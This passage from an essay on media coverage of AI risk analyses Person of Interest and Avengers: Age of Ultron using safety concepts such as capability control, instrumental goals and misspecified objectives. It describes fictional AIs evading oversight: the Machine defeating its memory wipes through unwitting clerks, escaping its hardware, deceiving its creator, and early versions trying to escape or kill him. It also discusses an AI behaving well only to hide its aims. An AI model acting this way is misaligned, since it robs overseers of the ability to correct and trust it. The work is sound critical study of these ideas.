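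In a GeekWire article, a professional scenario planner concluded that these two films reflected "fear mongering" by Musk, Hawking and Gates. According to the writer, the three men argued that AI would probably bring "a swift and certain end" to human dominance. Their actual statements were less definite. Hawking said "could", Musk said "potentially", and Gates was talking about a concern several decades off. The writer objected that an AI would have no reason to make destroying mankind or dominating the planet its goal, since these are human ambitions. This is a sound objection to Ultron, but not to Omohundro's chess robot, which goes after other people's computers and energy because they would improve its chess. The writer was responding to the films' version of the risk, which is easier to refute. The writer made a better point in saying that fame and intellect gave none of the three any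 special knowledge of the future, but didn't mention the AI researchers who had signed the open letter.

TheWrap, a Hollywood news site, tied its article to the hugely successful opening weekend of *Age of Ultron*. The reporter attributed Ultron's violence to a sophisticated design and unlimited access to networked knowledge, and mentioned in passing that unnamed executives and scholars wanted close human supervision of AI. The article's expert, University of Washington professor Carlos Guestrin, was "very optimistic" because people who are wary of the internet still shop on Amazon, and privacy policies exist to protect them. His answer addresses a worry about personal data, but the film is about a machine that wants to kill everyone, and the warnings were about machines that nobody can control. The article therefore covers three separate subjects without presenting any disagreement between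 them.

Of these films, *Chappie* had the least in common with the warnings about AI. Its hero is a police robot that an engineer reprograms to think for itself. The robot grows up like a child and tries to protect the people around it. The film's most destructive machine, the Moose, has a human operator. An article in The Conversation still introduced the film with Hawking's warning to the BBC, Gates's concern and Musk's donation, and claimed that scientists had "echoed" the issues it raised. The writer then discussed the campaign against autonomous weapons and ended by asking what rights a conscious robot should have. The film does raise that serious question, but Hawking, Gates and Musk were concerned about what AI might do to people.

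The physicist Marcelo Gleiser offered a closer match in WVAS's *Are We To Become Gods, The Destroyers Of Our World?* (2015), an essay for American public radio. He discussed *Ex Machina* alongside Bostrom's comparison of humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose survival depends on what people decide. Ava illustrates the comparison in some ways, because she escapes by understanding people better than they understand her. Gleiser also pointed out that a clever machine could work out what people find attractive and make itself hard to destroy, a possibility that most philosophical and scientific analyses leave out. The essay's only mistake is to ask readers to picture a conscious machine with feelings, which neither Bostrom's argument nor Hawking's requires.

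A writer for The Hindu came close to describing the idea of a misspecified goal. After several sentences about megalomaniacal computers, the writer remarked that human language is imprecise and translates badly into zeroes and ones, and that misunderstandings end in catastrophe.

### The experts object

Some of the experts used their interviews to complain about the coverage. In January 2015 Channel 4 News interviewed Garland about *Ex Machina* and spoke to Bostrom for the accompanying article, which the Oxford Martin School republished. Bostrom said that people thought about the plots of Hollywood films such as *The Terminator* and *Blade Runner* instead of how AI was really developing. He explained that humans dominate the earth because their ancestors were slightly more intelligent than other apes, and that strength and speed had little to do with it. The article ends with an air marshal's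 prediction that "the world of Terminator 2 is coming".

While publicising *Ex Machina*, its two scientific advisers, Shanahan and the science broadcaster Adam Rutherford, had to answer questions about Hawking's warnings. The Sunday Post asked them how long the human race had left if Hawking was right. "I think a good long while", said Shanahan, who saw no real prospect of anything like Ava within ten years but quite a good chance of human-level AI within a hundred. He added that reports often left out the timescale. He told Stuff that there was a lot of sophisticated thinking behind Hawking's view, and that a twenty-second soundbite loses all of it. Garland was less worried than the people whose warnings made his film topical. He told Stuff that every parent creates a new consciousness, and asked why anyone would want to stop a machine that might turn out better than us.

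Hawking gave the clearest correction in October 2015, in written answers on Reddit that *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted. A lecturer had written in about "The Terminator Conversation", which he had with every class he taught. He told students that the real danger was software ruthlessly optimising a function that people had written, and they replied that Hawking believed in evil AI. Hawking agreed with the lecturer, writing that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", and gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants. He also credited Omohundro with explaining why a machine with almost any goal would try to survive and gather resources.

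Hawking blamed the media for the misunderstanding, and they had contributed to it. Rappler's report of the BBC interview added that the scenario was like the *Terminator* films. The following June, SiliconANGLE's *The 3 most terrifying A.I. films of the last 3 years* (2015) asked whether Hawking had got his views from those films. But the people giving the warnings had contributed too. Musk had talked about demons and nuclear weapons. In his most quoted sentence, Hawking warned of a possible disaster without saying what the machine would be trying to do, so a reader who next sees a picture of Ultron is likely to imagine a machine with Ultron's aims.

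### Was the publicity worth it?

The case for tying news stories about AI risk to films is that it publicized the risk. Readers of The Sunday Post or a film trade site were unlikely to read a philosophy book from Oxford University Press, but in spring 2015 they were very likely to hear that Hawking was worried about AI. Several articles quoted him accurately, and Gleiser referred readers to Bostrom.

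In 2016 Eden argued against illustrating articles about AI risk with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face. He thought such articles led readers to expect machines that hate people, and gave sceptics an excuse to dismiss the whole subject. In his account the risk comes from indifference, as when people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, or when hunters wiped out the sea mink without meaning to. Eden had signed the open letter and was defending one side. He did not object to all films, and considered *2001* and *Ex Machina* subtler and more rational than stories about a robot uprising. If he is right, the choice of film matters a great deal, and an article about *Ex Machina* at least shows a machine that gets its way by planning.

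Stuart Russell eventually refused to give interviews until the journalist agreed "not to put a Terminator on it". He described this rule to Fortson, who interviewed him for The Times of London when *Human Compatible* came out in 2019. Fortson found it a little ironic from the man behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which tiny drones hunt down student protesters. Fortson also admitted that the newspaper had recently illustrated its review of Russell's book with a Terminator.

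### Thirty years of The New York Times

The best measurement of the coverage comes from Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). (Horvitz is the Microsoft researcher whom the BBC had contrasted with Gates.) Fast and Horvitz collected every New York Times article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers rated each paragraph's attitude to AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic and marked which hopes and concerns from a list appeared in it.

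The share of articles mentioning AI rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Fear of losing control did grow, and by the end the share of AI articles mentioning it was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s. That trend rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of the three workers had ticked the box. When they checked this method on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticks were wrong. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the real cases.

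None of this shows that films changed the coverage. The rise began more than four years before *Transcendence*. Fast and Horvitz call its cause unclear, but note that it followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting. The link between AI and the newspaper's keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s. Fast and Horvitz also grouped their results by year, which is too coarse to reveal a jump in the weeks after a premiere. Finding one would require comparing the weeks around each release with ordinary weeks and separating out articles that mention the film.

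Another difficulty is that Fast and Horvitz illustrated "loss of control" with "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". A worker could therefore tick that box for a paragraph describing the plot of *Ex Machina*, even if nobody in the article was worried about real machines, so some of the measured rise in fear may reflect film coverage. Fast and Horvitz found a similar trend in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, but they used a program trained on the same workers' labels, so it may have made the same mistake.

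In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, along with 57 interviews with people who work in AI. Their data start in 2018, too late to cover the films of 2014 and 2015. They found that by then people were arguing about how developers make AI, whether AI has anything like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development.

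### The same films in 2025

Ten years later, AI was in the news every day, and writers no longer needed a new film as an occasion to cover it. Instead, they used old films to explain it. The Conversation (2025) presented *Ex Machina* as a forerunner of current arguments about superintelligence and used Ava to ask whether machines might outdo people at creative work. Downey (2025), in *Creative Endings*, treated Ava as embodying the challenge that image-making programs pose to artists. Anandarajan and Simmers (2025), in *4 films that show how humans can fortify, or botch, their relationship with AI*, used films to give advice about handing tasks to machines, such as approving a loan or driving a car.

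## Constrained and unconstrained superintelligence in Person of Interest

*Person of Interest* ran on CBS for 103 episodes, from September 2011 to June 2016, and in its second season it was the fifth most watched programme in the United States. On 15 April 2014, three days before *Transcendence* opened, 10.7 million Americans watched an episode in which an AI seems to want a congressman dead. The series looked like a crime drama with a new case each week, and according to Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest‘s Creators Had To Fight For The Show To Include*, executives at first wanted the scripts to leave out the AI behind the cases. Jonathan Nolan, who created the series, and his fellow executive producer Greg Plageman insisted on including it. Much of their story is about how to limit a superintelligence and the drawbacks of doing so.

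After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the reclusive programmer Harold Finch (Michael Emerson) and his business partner Nathan Ingram build the Machine for the American government. It monitors emails, phone calls and security cameras to predict terrorist attacks. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government considers "irrelevant". Ingram secretly starts rescuing the irrelevant victims, and dies in 2010 when government agents arrange a bombing to keep the Machine secret. Finch survives the explosion, takes over Ingram's work and hires John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former CIA officer, to do the fighting. Sameen Shaw, a former government assassin, and Root, a hacker who all but worships the Machine, later join them.

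Finch fears the Machine as much as he fears the people who might misuse it, and he designs it accordingly.

### Nine digits

To protect citizens from their government, the Machine gives its users only one piece of information about a coming crime, a Social Security number. In Smithsonian magazine's *How TV’s “Person of Interest” Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, Nolan said he had wondered how anyone could build such a system without letting officials use it "to eliminate political rivals". His answer was a black box that takes in everything and shows people only the result. He compared it to Gmail, whose users let a program read their email because they are promised that no person will. Much of the design came from Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon surveillance project of the early 2000s under Admiral John Poindexter.

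Nobody can tell from a number whether its owner will be the killer or the victim, so Reese has to follow each person to find out. Before him, Ingram saved five people and lost seven. Officials misread the numbers too. In a third-season case described in Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, the Machine predicts that an assassin will crash a plane to kill one passenger, but the agency that receives the passenger's number takes it as a warning that he will embarrass the government by testifying.

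The rule is a form of capability control, because it limits what the Machine can communicate without changing its aims. It is weaker than it looks, because nine digits allow a billion different messages, or about thirty bits of information, and each message can send armed people after a particular person. In "Zero Day", from May 2013, Finch receives the number of Ernest Thornhill, the owner of a data-entry company, and he and Reese set out to protect him. The Machine invented Thornhill and used his number, the only kind of message it may send, to get help for itself.

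### Erased at midnight

The Machine invented Thornhill to get around another of Finch's limits, a nightly reset. Every night at midnight it deletes itself, and 1.618 seconds later it restarts with only its basic code and the numbers that matter to national security. In MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* (2024), a detailed recap of "Zero Day", Finch explains that the Machine had become attached to him, as a child does to a parent, and had rewritten its own code to look after him. He decided that "the world didn't need a person to protect it. It needed a machine." A program that starts over every night should not form attachments or pursue a plan for longer than a day.

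A flashback in "B.S.O.D.", the first episode of the last season, shows Finch deciding in 2006 to erase the Machine's memory. The Machine discovers the new code and pleads with him not to run it, but he does. At midnight the Machine says hello and asks whether he is its administrator. Ingram thinks the erasure is cruel. Finch answers, according to the Person of Interest Wiki, that letting the Machine evolve beyond its code is an "existential risk humanity cannot afford". The erasure also leads to deaths, because the Machine deletes its list of ordinary murders along with everything else.

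The Machine gets around the erasure by printing out its memory in code each day. The next day, Thornhill's employees, who have never met him, type the pages back in without knowing what they are. Thornhill's bank account grew from one penny to $20 million in six months. Finch thought he had made the Machine too uncreative to do anything like this.

Omohundro's argument about the chess robot explains why the Machine would try to preserve its memory. Memory is an instrumental goal because it helps a system do almost any job better. A machine that can foresee its nightly memory wipe therefore has a reason to save what it knows somewhere else, and anything it can write to one day and read the next will do, including a room full of clerks. Finch wiped the memory inside the computer but left the Machine able to trade, hire staff and send email. These abilities also undermine the nine-digit rule,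 which limits only what the Machine tells its official users.

### Nobody can log in

Finch also closed the Machine to outside control. It repairs and updates itself, and nobody can change its code without physical access to the hardware, except in an emergency after a cyberattack. This keeps out hackers, foreign spies and officials who want a list of their opponents, but it also prevents Finch from correcting a mistake he notices after delivery.

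Finch's lock does not fit obviously into either of Bostrom's two groups of safety measures. Capability control limits what a machine can reach, but the lock only restricts who can access the Machine, which can still watch, spend and telephone. The lock belongs with motivation selection because it preserves the Machine's motives, as Gandhi preserves his by refusing the pill, but it is useful only if those motives were right to begin with.

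The emergency procedure is the weak point. In "Zero Day", a virus floods the Machine with false data until it has to restart. It then calls a payphone for help, and whoever answers has complete access for 24 hours. Decima, a private intelligence firm run by former British spy John Greer, has spread the virus to take that call. Finch splices the line so that Root and Reese both receive it.

In the next episode, "God Mode", they race to the nuclear site that houses the Machine and find it gone. Finch had planted code that would free the Machine if anyone tried to seize it. The Machine had impersonated an official to confirm the order for the move, then spent five weeks moving itself out. The government later tries to shut the Machine down but only cuts its own connection to it.

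A minor incident in "God Mode" shows how little a literal prohibition constrains the Machine. Finch's code forbids it to tell anyone where it is. According to MetaFilter's recap, *Person of Interest*, it instead sends Reese to the library, where a book code leads him to a photograph that serves as a clue.

### The chess lessons

Flashbacks in "Prophets" (October 2014) show why Finch distrusts his own work. In October 2001, an early version of the Machine adds code to itself and claims that he wrote it. In November, another version breaks into Ingram's computer and ignores orders to stop, so Finch shuts it down. In December, a third sets fire to a server and tries to suffocate him. Finch builds 43 versions. The Person of Interest Wiki records that one learned to care about people, while the others tried to escape, kill Finch or kill each other.

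Finch teaches values to the version he keeps, which is motivation selection by value learning. In "If-Then-Else" (January 2015), another set of flashbacks shows him playing chess with it in a park in 2003. Once it wins regularly, he tells it that he dislikes the game, which comes from a time when people thought some lives were worth more than others. He says that nobody should assign values to people and sacrifice them like chess pieces, and that anyone who treats life as a game of chess deserves to lose.

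Because the Machine will not sacrifice people, it has fewer plans to choose from. In the same episode, gunmen trap Finch's team in the New York Stock Exchange while the Machine simulates possible plans in fractions of a second. Finch dies in one simulation, Reese and Root in another. With time running out, the Machine settles on a plan that gives the team a 2.07 per cent chance of survival. Shaw's arrival with explosives raises the figure to 22.48 per cent, but then the lift stops working. Shaw volunteers to run back under fire and press the override button, so the Machine has not sacrificed anyone.

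The lesson had apparently failed nine months earlier, in "Death Benefit", the episode that CBS broadcast just before *Transcendence* opened. The Machine sends the number of Roger McCourt, a congressman. Finch's team protects him from attackers, then learns that he has agreed to help Decima get access to the government's surveillance feeds in return for stock tips. Decima could use those feeds to switch on a rival AI called Samaritan. The team concludes that the Machine wants them to kill McCourt. Reese and Shaw are willing, but Finch is appalled. They leave McCourt alive, and Samaritan begins a 24-hour trial.

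Perhaps the Machine had learned a weaker principle than the one Finch taught, such as that killing is permissible to save enough lives. Finch allows it to communicate only nine digits, so it can't explain itself. This limit may hide a flaw in its values from Finch, the one person who might have corrected it.

The limit on memory causes worse trouble. In "SNAFU", early in the final season, Finch restarts a damaged Machine that can no longer tell past from present. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine relives Finch destroying its 42 earlier versions and the killings that Reese and Root have committed. It classes all three as threats and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch repairs it by showing it the people it has helped to save. If the Machine's good conduct depends on remembering why these people deserve its trust, then erasing its memory every night put that conduct at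 risk. Capability control can therefore interfere with motivation selection.

### Samaritan

Samaritan begins as a competing government project by a former classmate of Finch's. It has none of Finch's precautions. It accepts outside direction, and its operators can aim it at anyone they choose. When Greer first switches it on, he orders it to find Finch. At the end of the third season, he asks for its commands instead.

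Hardly anyone in the story knows that Samaritan exists. It finds recruits through an online contest, employs killers and speaks through a small boy. In "Prophets" it alters the result of the election for governor of New York, then has the winner killed so that her deputy takes office. A pollster whose forecast was right suspects fraud, and Finch saves his life by persuading him that his figures were wrong. In January 2015 Samaritan crashes the stock market. The boy then tells a White House official exactly where the market will close that day, and his figure proves correct, as Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Shows Us Why Stephen Hawking Is Worried About AI* describes.

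Control, the official who supposedly supervises Samaritan, demands to see a captured hard drive. Samaritan's representative responds by switching the system off, and the government gives in because it has lost all its intelligence data. The users depend on Samaritan so heavily that switching it off, usually a safeguard, is a threat against them.

Nolan explained the secrecy in Gizmodo's *Forget Skynet*, an interview from the same month. With Musk and Hawking warning about AI in the news, he liked to play a game called "What if it already happened?" People no longer think a god controls the weather, he argued, so they would be slow to suspect an intelligence behind markets and elections, especially a subtle one. The op-ed about *Transcendence* was vague about how an AI might manipulate markets and leaders. These episodes give a fairly concrete account, in which the AI uses money, forged records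 and people who do not know whom they serve. But Samaritan can look up much of what another AI would have to guess, because the government has already wired the country for surveillance and gives it the feeds.

### Defeat or release

By the end of the fourth season Samaritan has almost won. In "YHWH" (May 2015) it causes blackouts across the country to drive the Machine out of the power grid, where it has been hiding. Finch and Root save only a compressed core, which they carry away in a briefcase. Finch rebuilds the Machine as an open system that his friends can question directly, then closes it again. He lets it fight openly at his side only after Root's death.

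The plot supports an argument that people also make about real AI, that a system that observes limits will lose to one that doesn't, so a careful maker has to choose between losing and removing the limits. Plageman saw the parallel when he spoke to Maass in *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*. He compared AI development to the Manhattan Project, except that Silicon Valley billionaires were now racing alongside governments, and named DeepMind as a company to look up. He added that Finch had built a machine that Finch believed was sympathetic to people, "but what if someone built one that didn't take that into consideration at all?"

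The argument has some force, since Finch's limits do slow the Machine down and a maker who is alone in adopting such limits gives rivals an advantage. But the events of the series fit the conclusion badly. Finch's code had freed the Machine from its hardware in 2013, almost a year before Samaritan's trial began. The Machine's two worst setbacks after that came when Finch's team refused to kill McCourt and when the Machine gave away its position in the grid by saving Root and Finch. Both resulted from scruples, so removing technical limits would have prevented neither. To compete on equal terms, the Machine would have to give up its concern for individual lives, which would make it a second Samaritan. Plageman told Gizmodo that the Machine might be able to crash a stock market too, but might "think better of it".

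Samaritan's lead also results from human decisions. Congress had cancelled it when the Machine was ready first. It returns because a senator approves it after a bombing that Greer engineered and pinned on a violent privacy group. The senator could have refused, and the government could have withdrawn the feeds later, at least before it came to depend on them. Finch, working alone and in hiding, sees only his own two options, defeat or release. Another option is for a government, or several together, to limit both machines, which would remove the penalty for being careful, though such rules would be hard to enforce against a firm like Decima.

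The case for release also depends on how sure Finch can be about the rival. In ".exe" (June 2016), he hesitates to use Ice-9, a virus that will destroy both Samaritan and the Machine. The Machine shows him a simulation of a world in which he never built it, where Samaritan still exists and is unopposed. The Person of Interest Wiki gives such simulations a probability of 96.8 per cent. No real developer has such evidence. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German atomic bomb, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near having one. People in a race can abandon their precautions to beat a competitor who is far behind or doesn't exist.

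Finch activates Ice-9, which also wrecks much of the world's computing. In the finale, "return 0", a copy of Samaritan escapes to a satellite. Reese dies sending a copy of the Machine after it. The Machine's copy defeats Samaritan's and later returns to Earth.

### One good machine in forty-three

The Machine is safe at the end because of its aims. It has escaped its hardware, evaded its erasure and hired its own staff, all of which a machine with worse aims could have done as easily. Some of its conduct looks much like Samaritan's. It sets up companies under false names and employs people who don't know what they are working on. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, one of these companies installs boxes on the power grid and forbids its workers to look inside, and a worker who does look disappears.

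Viewers forgive this because the writers show them the world from the Machine's point of view and keep proving Root right to trust it. Finch has much less evidence than viewers do. Forty-two of his 43 attempts turned against him or each other, and he kept the one that behaved well. A version that behaved well only to hide its aims would have passed the same test. Nolan and Plageman could make the Machine sincere by writing it that way, but a real developer who copied Finch's method would have no such guarantee. Greer is as confident in Samaritan as Root is in the Machine, so any rule that lets makers release a system they trust would also let him release his.

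The writers give Finch some evidence towards the end. The Machine has known the password for the Ice-9 virus all along and could have imitated his voice to activate it, but it leaves the choice to him, even though the virus will destroy the Machine. Omohundro's chess robot would do the opposite. Yet in "return 0" the Machine deceives Finch by sending him to the wrong rooftop, so that Reese can die in his place. Finch had originally erased its memory because of this habit of protecting him on its own initiative.

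### What Nolan and Plageman read, and whom they met

The idea came from *The Dark Knight* (2008), co-written by Nolan, in which Batman turns the city's mobile phones into a surveillance system. According to Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025), Nolan understood at the time that only neural networks could process so much data, but the films had no room to explore this. He had been thinking about AI since 2006, when he began work on *Interstellar*, which features loyal robots. He told Smithsonian magazine that the writers went "again and again" to the journalist Shane Harris about surveillance.

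Nolan read Ray Kurzweil on AI. In Press and Appearances' *Executive Producers Jonah Nolan and Greg Plageman Talk Person of Interest* (2013), he called some of Kurzweil's leaps "highly speculative" but was taken with the puzzle that by the time researchers realise they have built something as intelligent as themselves, it will probably be twice as intelligent. He rejected the idea of a single Singularity, and in 2014 he told Gizmodo that new forms of life seldom converge and that AI would probably arrive as many competing organisms. The following January, he and Plageman gave this as one reason for having two AIs in the show. Plageman added that nobody knew whether an AI would have a sense of morality, so they made one that did and one that might not. The plot is simpler than Nolan's theory because it has only two serious contenders and ends with one.

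According to Semafor, Nolan also talked to people in the industry, including Elon Musk and two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Semafor reports that he credits them and the writers for the accuracy of the technical details. These include a gunfight over games consoles, which the heroes want for their graphics chips, and an AI stealing generators for power. Semafor does not say when the conversations took place or connect any of them to Finch's constraints.

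The show's contact with the risk debate is easier to date. In *Person of Interest DVD*, Omohundro (2014) announced a recorded discussion with Nolan and Plageman about the future of AI, a special feature on the third-season discs. The Machine's efforts to keep its memory follow Omohundro's reasoning closely, but "Zero Day" aired more than a year before the announcement, and there is no record that the writers had read his work by then. The public warnings cannot have inspired Samaritan either, because it was running by May 2014, before Bostrom's book appeared and before Musk and Hawking made their best-known remarks. When Nolan mentioned Musk and Hawking in January 2015, he was connecting an existing story to the news.

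In 2014 Nolan was "pretty confident" that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, would emerge within ten years. Semafor judged in 2025 that this seemed about right. Nolan told the publication that he claimed no gift for prophecy, because "the pieces of it were right there if you cared to look at them". He described the present as the time before another sentient species emerges, and said that this was "happening right now". In a 2024 interview for the Sundance Festival, he was more worried about people misusing AI or being misled by it, and expected its manipulation of social media and public opinion to be "a disaster". Such manipulation is closer to Samaritan's methods than to a robot uprising, though people would be directing the AI.

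## Misspecified goals in Avengers: Age of Ultron and other stories

Tony Stark, the billionaire inventor in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, works on his AI for three days, whereas Harold Finch spends years teaching his Machine and limiting what it can do. Stark's AI, Ultron, wakes up during a party and soon concludes that the way to bring peace is to wipe out humanity. The film grossed $1.4 billion worldwide, more than thirteen times as much as *Transcendence*, and journalists used Ultron to illustrate the warnings of 2014 and 2015. The details of the plot make Ultron a much less clear example of a misspecified goal than he first seems to be, which is an AI asked to bring peace but not told that people should survive.

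### From the sceptre to Sokovia

Stark (Robert Downey Jr.) and his fellow superheroes have fought off one alien invasion. Early in the film Wanda Maximoff, who can put visions into people's minds, shows Stark a larger one, with his friends dead or dying. He decides that Earth needs a defence system that works without the Avengers, and calls it "a suit of armor around the world". Downey described it as "a bouncer at our planet's rope". The Critics at Large review *Fighting for Fun* (2015) traces the scheme to Stark's sense of his own mortality and his fragile ego. Stark tells only one colleague, Bruce Banner (Mark Ruffalo), because he doesn't want to argue with the others.

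Both comparisons omit the hard part, which is defining whom to keep out. Stark is thinking of invaders from space. But a system that protects Earth from anything dangerous would have to decide whether to count people, who have killed far more people than aliens have, and Stark never writes down an answer.

Stark also lacks an intelligence good enough to run the system, until he finds one in the gem of an alien sceptre that the Avengers have captured. The intelligence resembles a network of neurons, and neither Stark nor Banner knows what its makers meant it to do. They spend three days trying to connect it to Stark's program and fail. J.A.R.V.I.S., Stark's computer assistant, keeps trying while they are at a party and succeeds.

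Nobody decides to switch Ultron on or tests him. J.A.R.V.I.S. tries to call Stark, but Ultron disables him first. Almost at once, Ultron has access to the internet and the Iron Legion, Stark's squad of robots. Finch's limits on the Machine in *Person of Interest* had gaps, but Stark has set no limits on Ultron. A computer with no outside connection would at least have kept Ultron in the laboratory until someone returned.

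Ultron builds a body from robot parts, interrupts the guests and tells them that the only path to peace is "the Avengers' extinction". He then escapes to a base in Sokovia, a fictional country in Eastern Europe, and builds an army of drones that he can control or inhabit. He acquires vibranium, a rare metal, and takes over a scientist's mind to make her build him a better body. Apart from the mind control, this part of the plot is plausible, because Ultron is pursuing the same instrumental goals as Omohundro's chess robot.

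By now Ultron wants to kill everyone. He builds an engine that lifts a large part of Sokovia's capital into the sky, so that he can drop it like a meteor and cause a mass extinction. Godwin (2015), in *Building Ultron*, dismissed this as a brute-force scheme that people could easily understand and defeat. Godwin thought a real superintelligence could wait, since it doesn't age, and could do its damage in gentle nudges, because people are bad at reacting to slow threats such as global warming. Samaritan in *Person of Interest* comes much closer to this. Ultron's plan is also an odd way to save the planet, because an impact big enough to kill everyone would kill many other species too.

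### What "peace" would have to mean

A goal of peace can lead a machine to exterminate humanity, but whether it does depends on exactly what the machine has to minimise. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that 400,000 people a year die by violence in a world of 8 billion, and that neither figure changes. Stark tells a machine to keep the number of violent deaths over the next 100 years as low as possible. Leaving people alone would result in 100 × 400,000 = 40 million violent deaths, while killing everyone would result in 8 billion, two hundred times as many. The machine would therefore not choose extermination under this goal.

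Killing everyone would cause 8 billion deaths at once and prevent 400,000 a year after that, so the deaths prevented would equal the deaths caused after 8 billion ÷ 400,000 = 20,000 years. Over any longer period, extermination gives the lower total. It would also meet Stark's goal if he asked for a peaceful world at the end and forgot to count the deaths on the way, since an empty planet has no violence. "Peace in our time", the phrase that Ultron takes from Stark, is too vague to show which of these he meant.

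The machine could cause fewer violent deaths by stopping people from having children. The population would then die out over about a century without a massacre. If it shrank steadily, and violence shrank with it, there would be an average of 200,000 violent deaths a year, or 20 million in all. That is fewer than if the machine left people alone, even over the 100-year period in which extermination compared so badly.

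| What the machine minimises | People left alone | Everyone killed now | No more births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent deaths over 100 years | 40 million | 8 billion | 20 million |
| Violent deaths over 20,000 years | 8 billion | 8 billion | 20 million |
| Violent deaths over 50,000 years | 20 billion | 8 billion | 20 million |
| Violent deaths per year, once the last person alive today has died | 400,000 | 0 | 0 |

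An economist might suggest giving less weight to distant years. If each year counts 1 per cent less than the one before, all future violent deaths add up to at most 400,000 ÷ 0.01 = 40 million, however long the future lasts, which is fewer than killing everyone would cause. Killing everyone would lower the total only if the discount were below 0.005 per cent a year. Stopping births would still lower it at a 1 per cent discount, to about 15 million.

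If Stark forbade the machine to interfere with births, it might instead keep everyone sedated in separate rooms, much like Stuart Armstrong's concrete coffins. Each new rule excludes a bad plan that Stark has thought of, but the machine searches among the plans he hasn't. Comedy writers get jokes out of this kind of literal obedience. The machine can do harm without hatred or any error in its arithmetic, because Stark gave it the wrong goal.

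### An angry machine

In the film, though, nobody gives Ultron a goal as definite as any of these. Stark's program was unfinished when the alien intelligence woke up inside it, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes that intelligence as having "a mission of its own". If that is right, even the most careful definition of peace would not have helped, because Ultron would not have taken his aims from it. Stark's mistake was to build a defence system around a mind whose aims he didn't know, and he could have avoided it only by studying that mind first or leaving it alone.

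Ultron is also furious. When he goes to the arms dealer Ulysses Klaue for vibranium, Klaue takes him for one of Stark's creations, and Ultron severs Klaue's arm. The attack doesn't advance his goal of peace or get him more vibranium. The critic in Film Comment's *Deep Focus* wrote of Ultron's "Oedipal hatred for Stark", mixed with some self-hatred because his code comes partly from Stark's mind. While strafing the Avengers from a stolen jet, he sings the song from Disney's *Pinocchio* about having no strings. Shmoop's study guide *Ultron (James Spader)* connects the song with his wish to be more than a programmable device.

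Ultron's aims shift as well. In his speech at the party he wants the Avengers dead for the sake of peace, but he also asks how humanity can be saved "if it's not allowed to evolve". Later he complains that people have had every opportunity to improve, and brings up Noah and the dinosaurs. Shmoop takes him to want nearly everyone dead so that the rest will be better, but in the summary on Disney+'s *Marvel Studios' Avengers* he seeks "world peace" through mass extinction. These goals are different, because survivors who could evolve would probably go on fighting, and extinction would leave nobody to evolve. Omohundro expected a rational machine to protect its goal from change, but Ultron hardly seems to have a clear goal to protect.

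Without feelings, Ultron would have no reason to maim Klaue or to sing. He might still attack the Avengers first, since they are the people most able to stop him, but he wouldn't announce it at a party. His reasons for wanting to kill everyone are so muddled that it is impossible to say whether he would still want to. The chess robot has no feelings and is dangerous anyway. Ultron is probably best understood as an angry villain who uses a misspecified goal as an excuse. Viewers remember the anger and may conclude that a machine without a temper would be safe, but a calm machine could behave as described in any row of the table.

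### Whedon's Frankenstein

Joss Whedon, who wrote and directed the film, wanted an angry machine. According to SlashFilm's *Joss Whedon Explains Ultron As A "Genuinely Disturbed" Robot*, he told Empire magazine that Ultron is "not a creature of logic". He told Entertainment Weekly that the story was "our new Frankenstein myth", about a creation that asks why it was made and wants "to kill Daddy". In the same remarks, which Dark Horizons' *Whedon Calls His “Ultron” Robot “Bonkers”* reprinted, he said he couldn't remember another AI film in which the robot was the most emotionally unstable character. In an interview that JoBlo quoted, he said he loved Ultron "because he's so pissed off". James Spader, who plays Ultron, called the character "a very dangerous child".

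Den of Geek's *Ultron and the meaning of robots and AI in modern sci-fi movies* summed up the Frankenstein plot as a created being that behaves in a way its maker hadn't anticipated. That description also covers a misspecified goal, but the causes are different. In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein abandons his creature, other people drive it away, and misery makes it violent. A kinder maker might have prevented the murders, but kindness would make no difference to a machine that is counting violent deaths over 50,000 years. Ultron doesn't fit Shelley's pattern well either, because he turns on people within minutes of waking, before anyone has had time to mistreat him.

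In the comics, Hank Pym builds Ultron. Whedon gave the job to Stark and Banner, and explained in We Got This Covered's *Joss Whedon Explains His Changes To Ultron In Avengers* that he had to make the disaster "their responsibility without making it their fault". This may be why the script includes an alien gem, since the fault would have been Stark's if Ultron had only carried out a badly worded order. The gem makes Stark less to blame, but it also obscures what he did wrong. Godwin thought the comics' version was more prescient and more frightening, because in it Ultron starts as an experiment in AI and escapes control by rapidly improving himself.

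Whedon had an outline by December 2012 and a draft by April 2013, more than a year before Bostrom's book and the best-known remarks by Musk and Hawking, so he did not get the story from the public warnings about AI. Besides Shelley and the comics, he mentioned a story by Ray Bradbury, according to MovieWeb. These interviews contain no reference to research on AI risk, so the likeness between Ultron's reasoning and a misspecified goal is probably a coincidence, or something Whedon picked up from older science fiction.

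### Vision and the hammer

The Avengers steal the better body before Ultron can use it, and Stark and Banner secretly upload J.A.R.V.I.S., who survived by hiding in the internet. This is much like their first experiment, with the same gem and again without tests. Steve Rogers (Captain America) reasonably tries to stop them. Thor completes the process with a bolt of lightning, creating Vision (Paul Bettany), who is gentle, sides with the Avengers and destroys Ultron's last drone.

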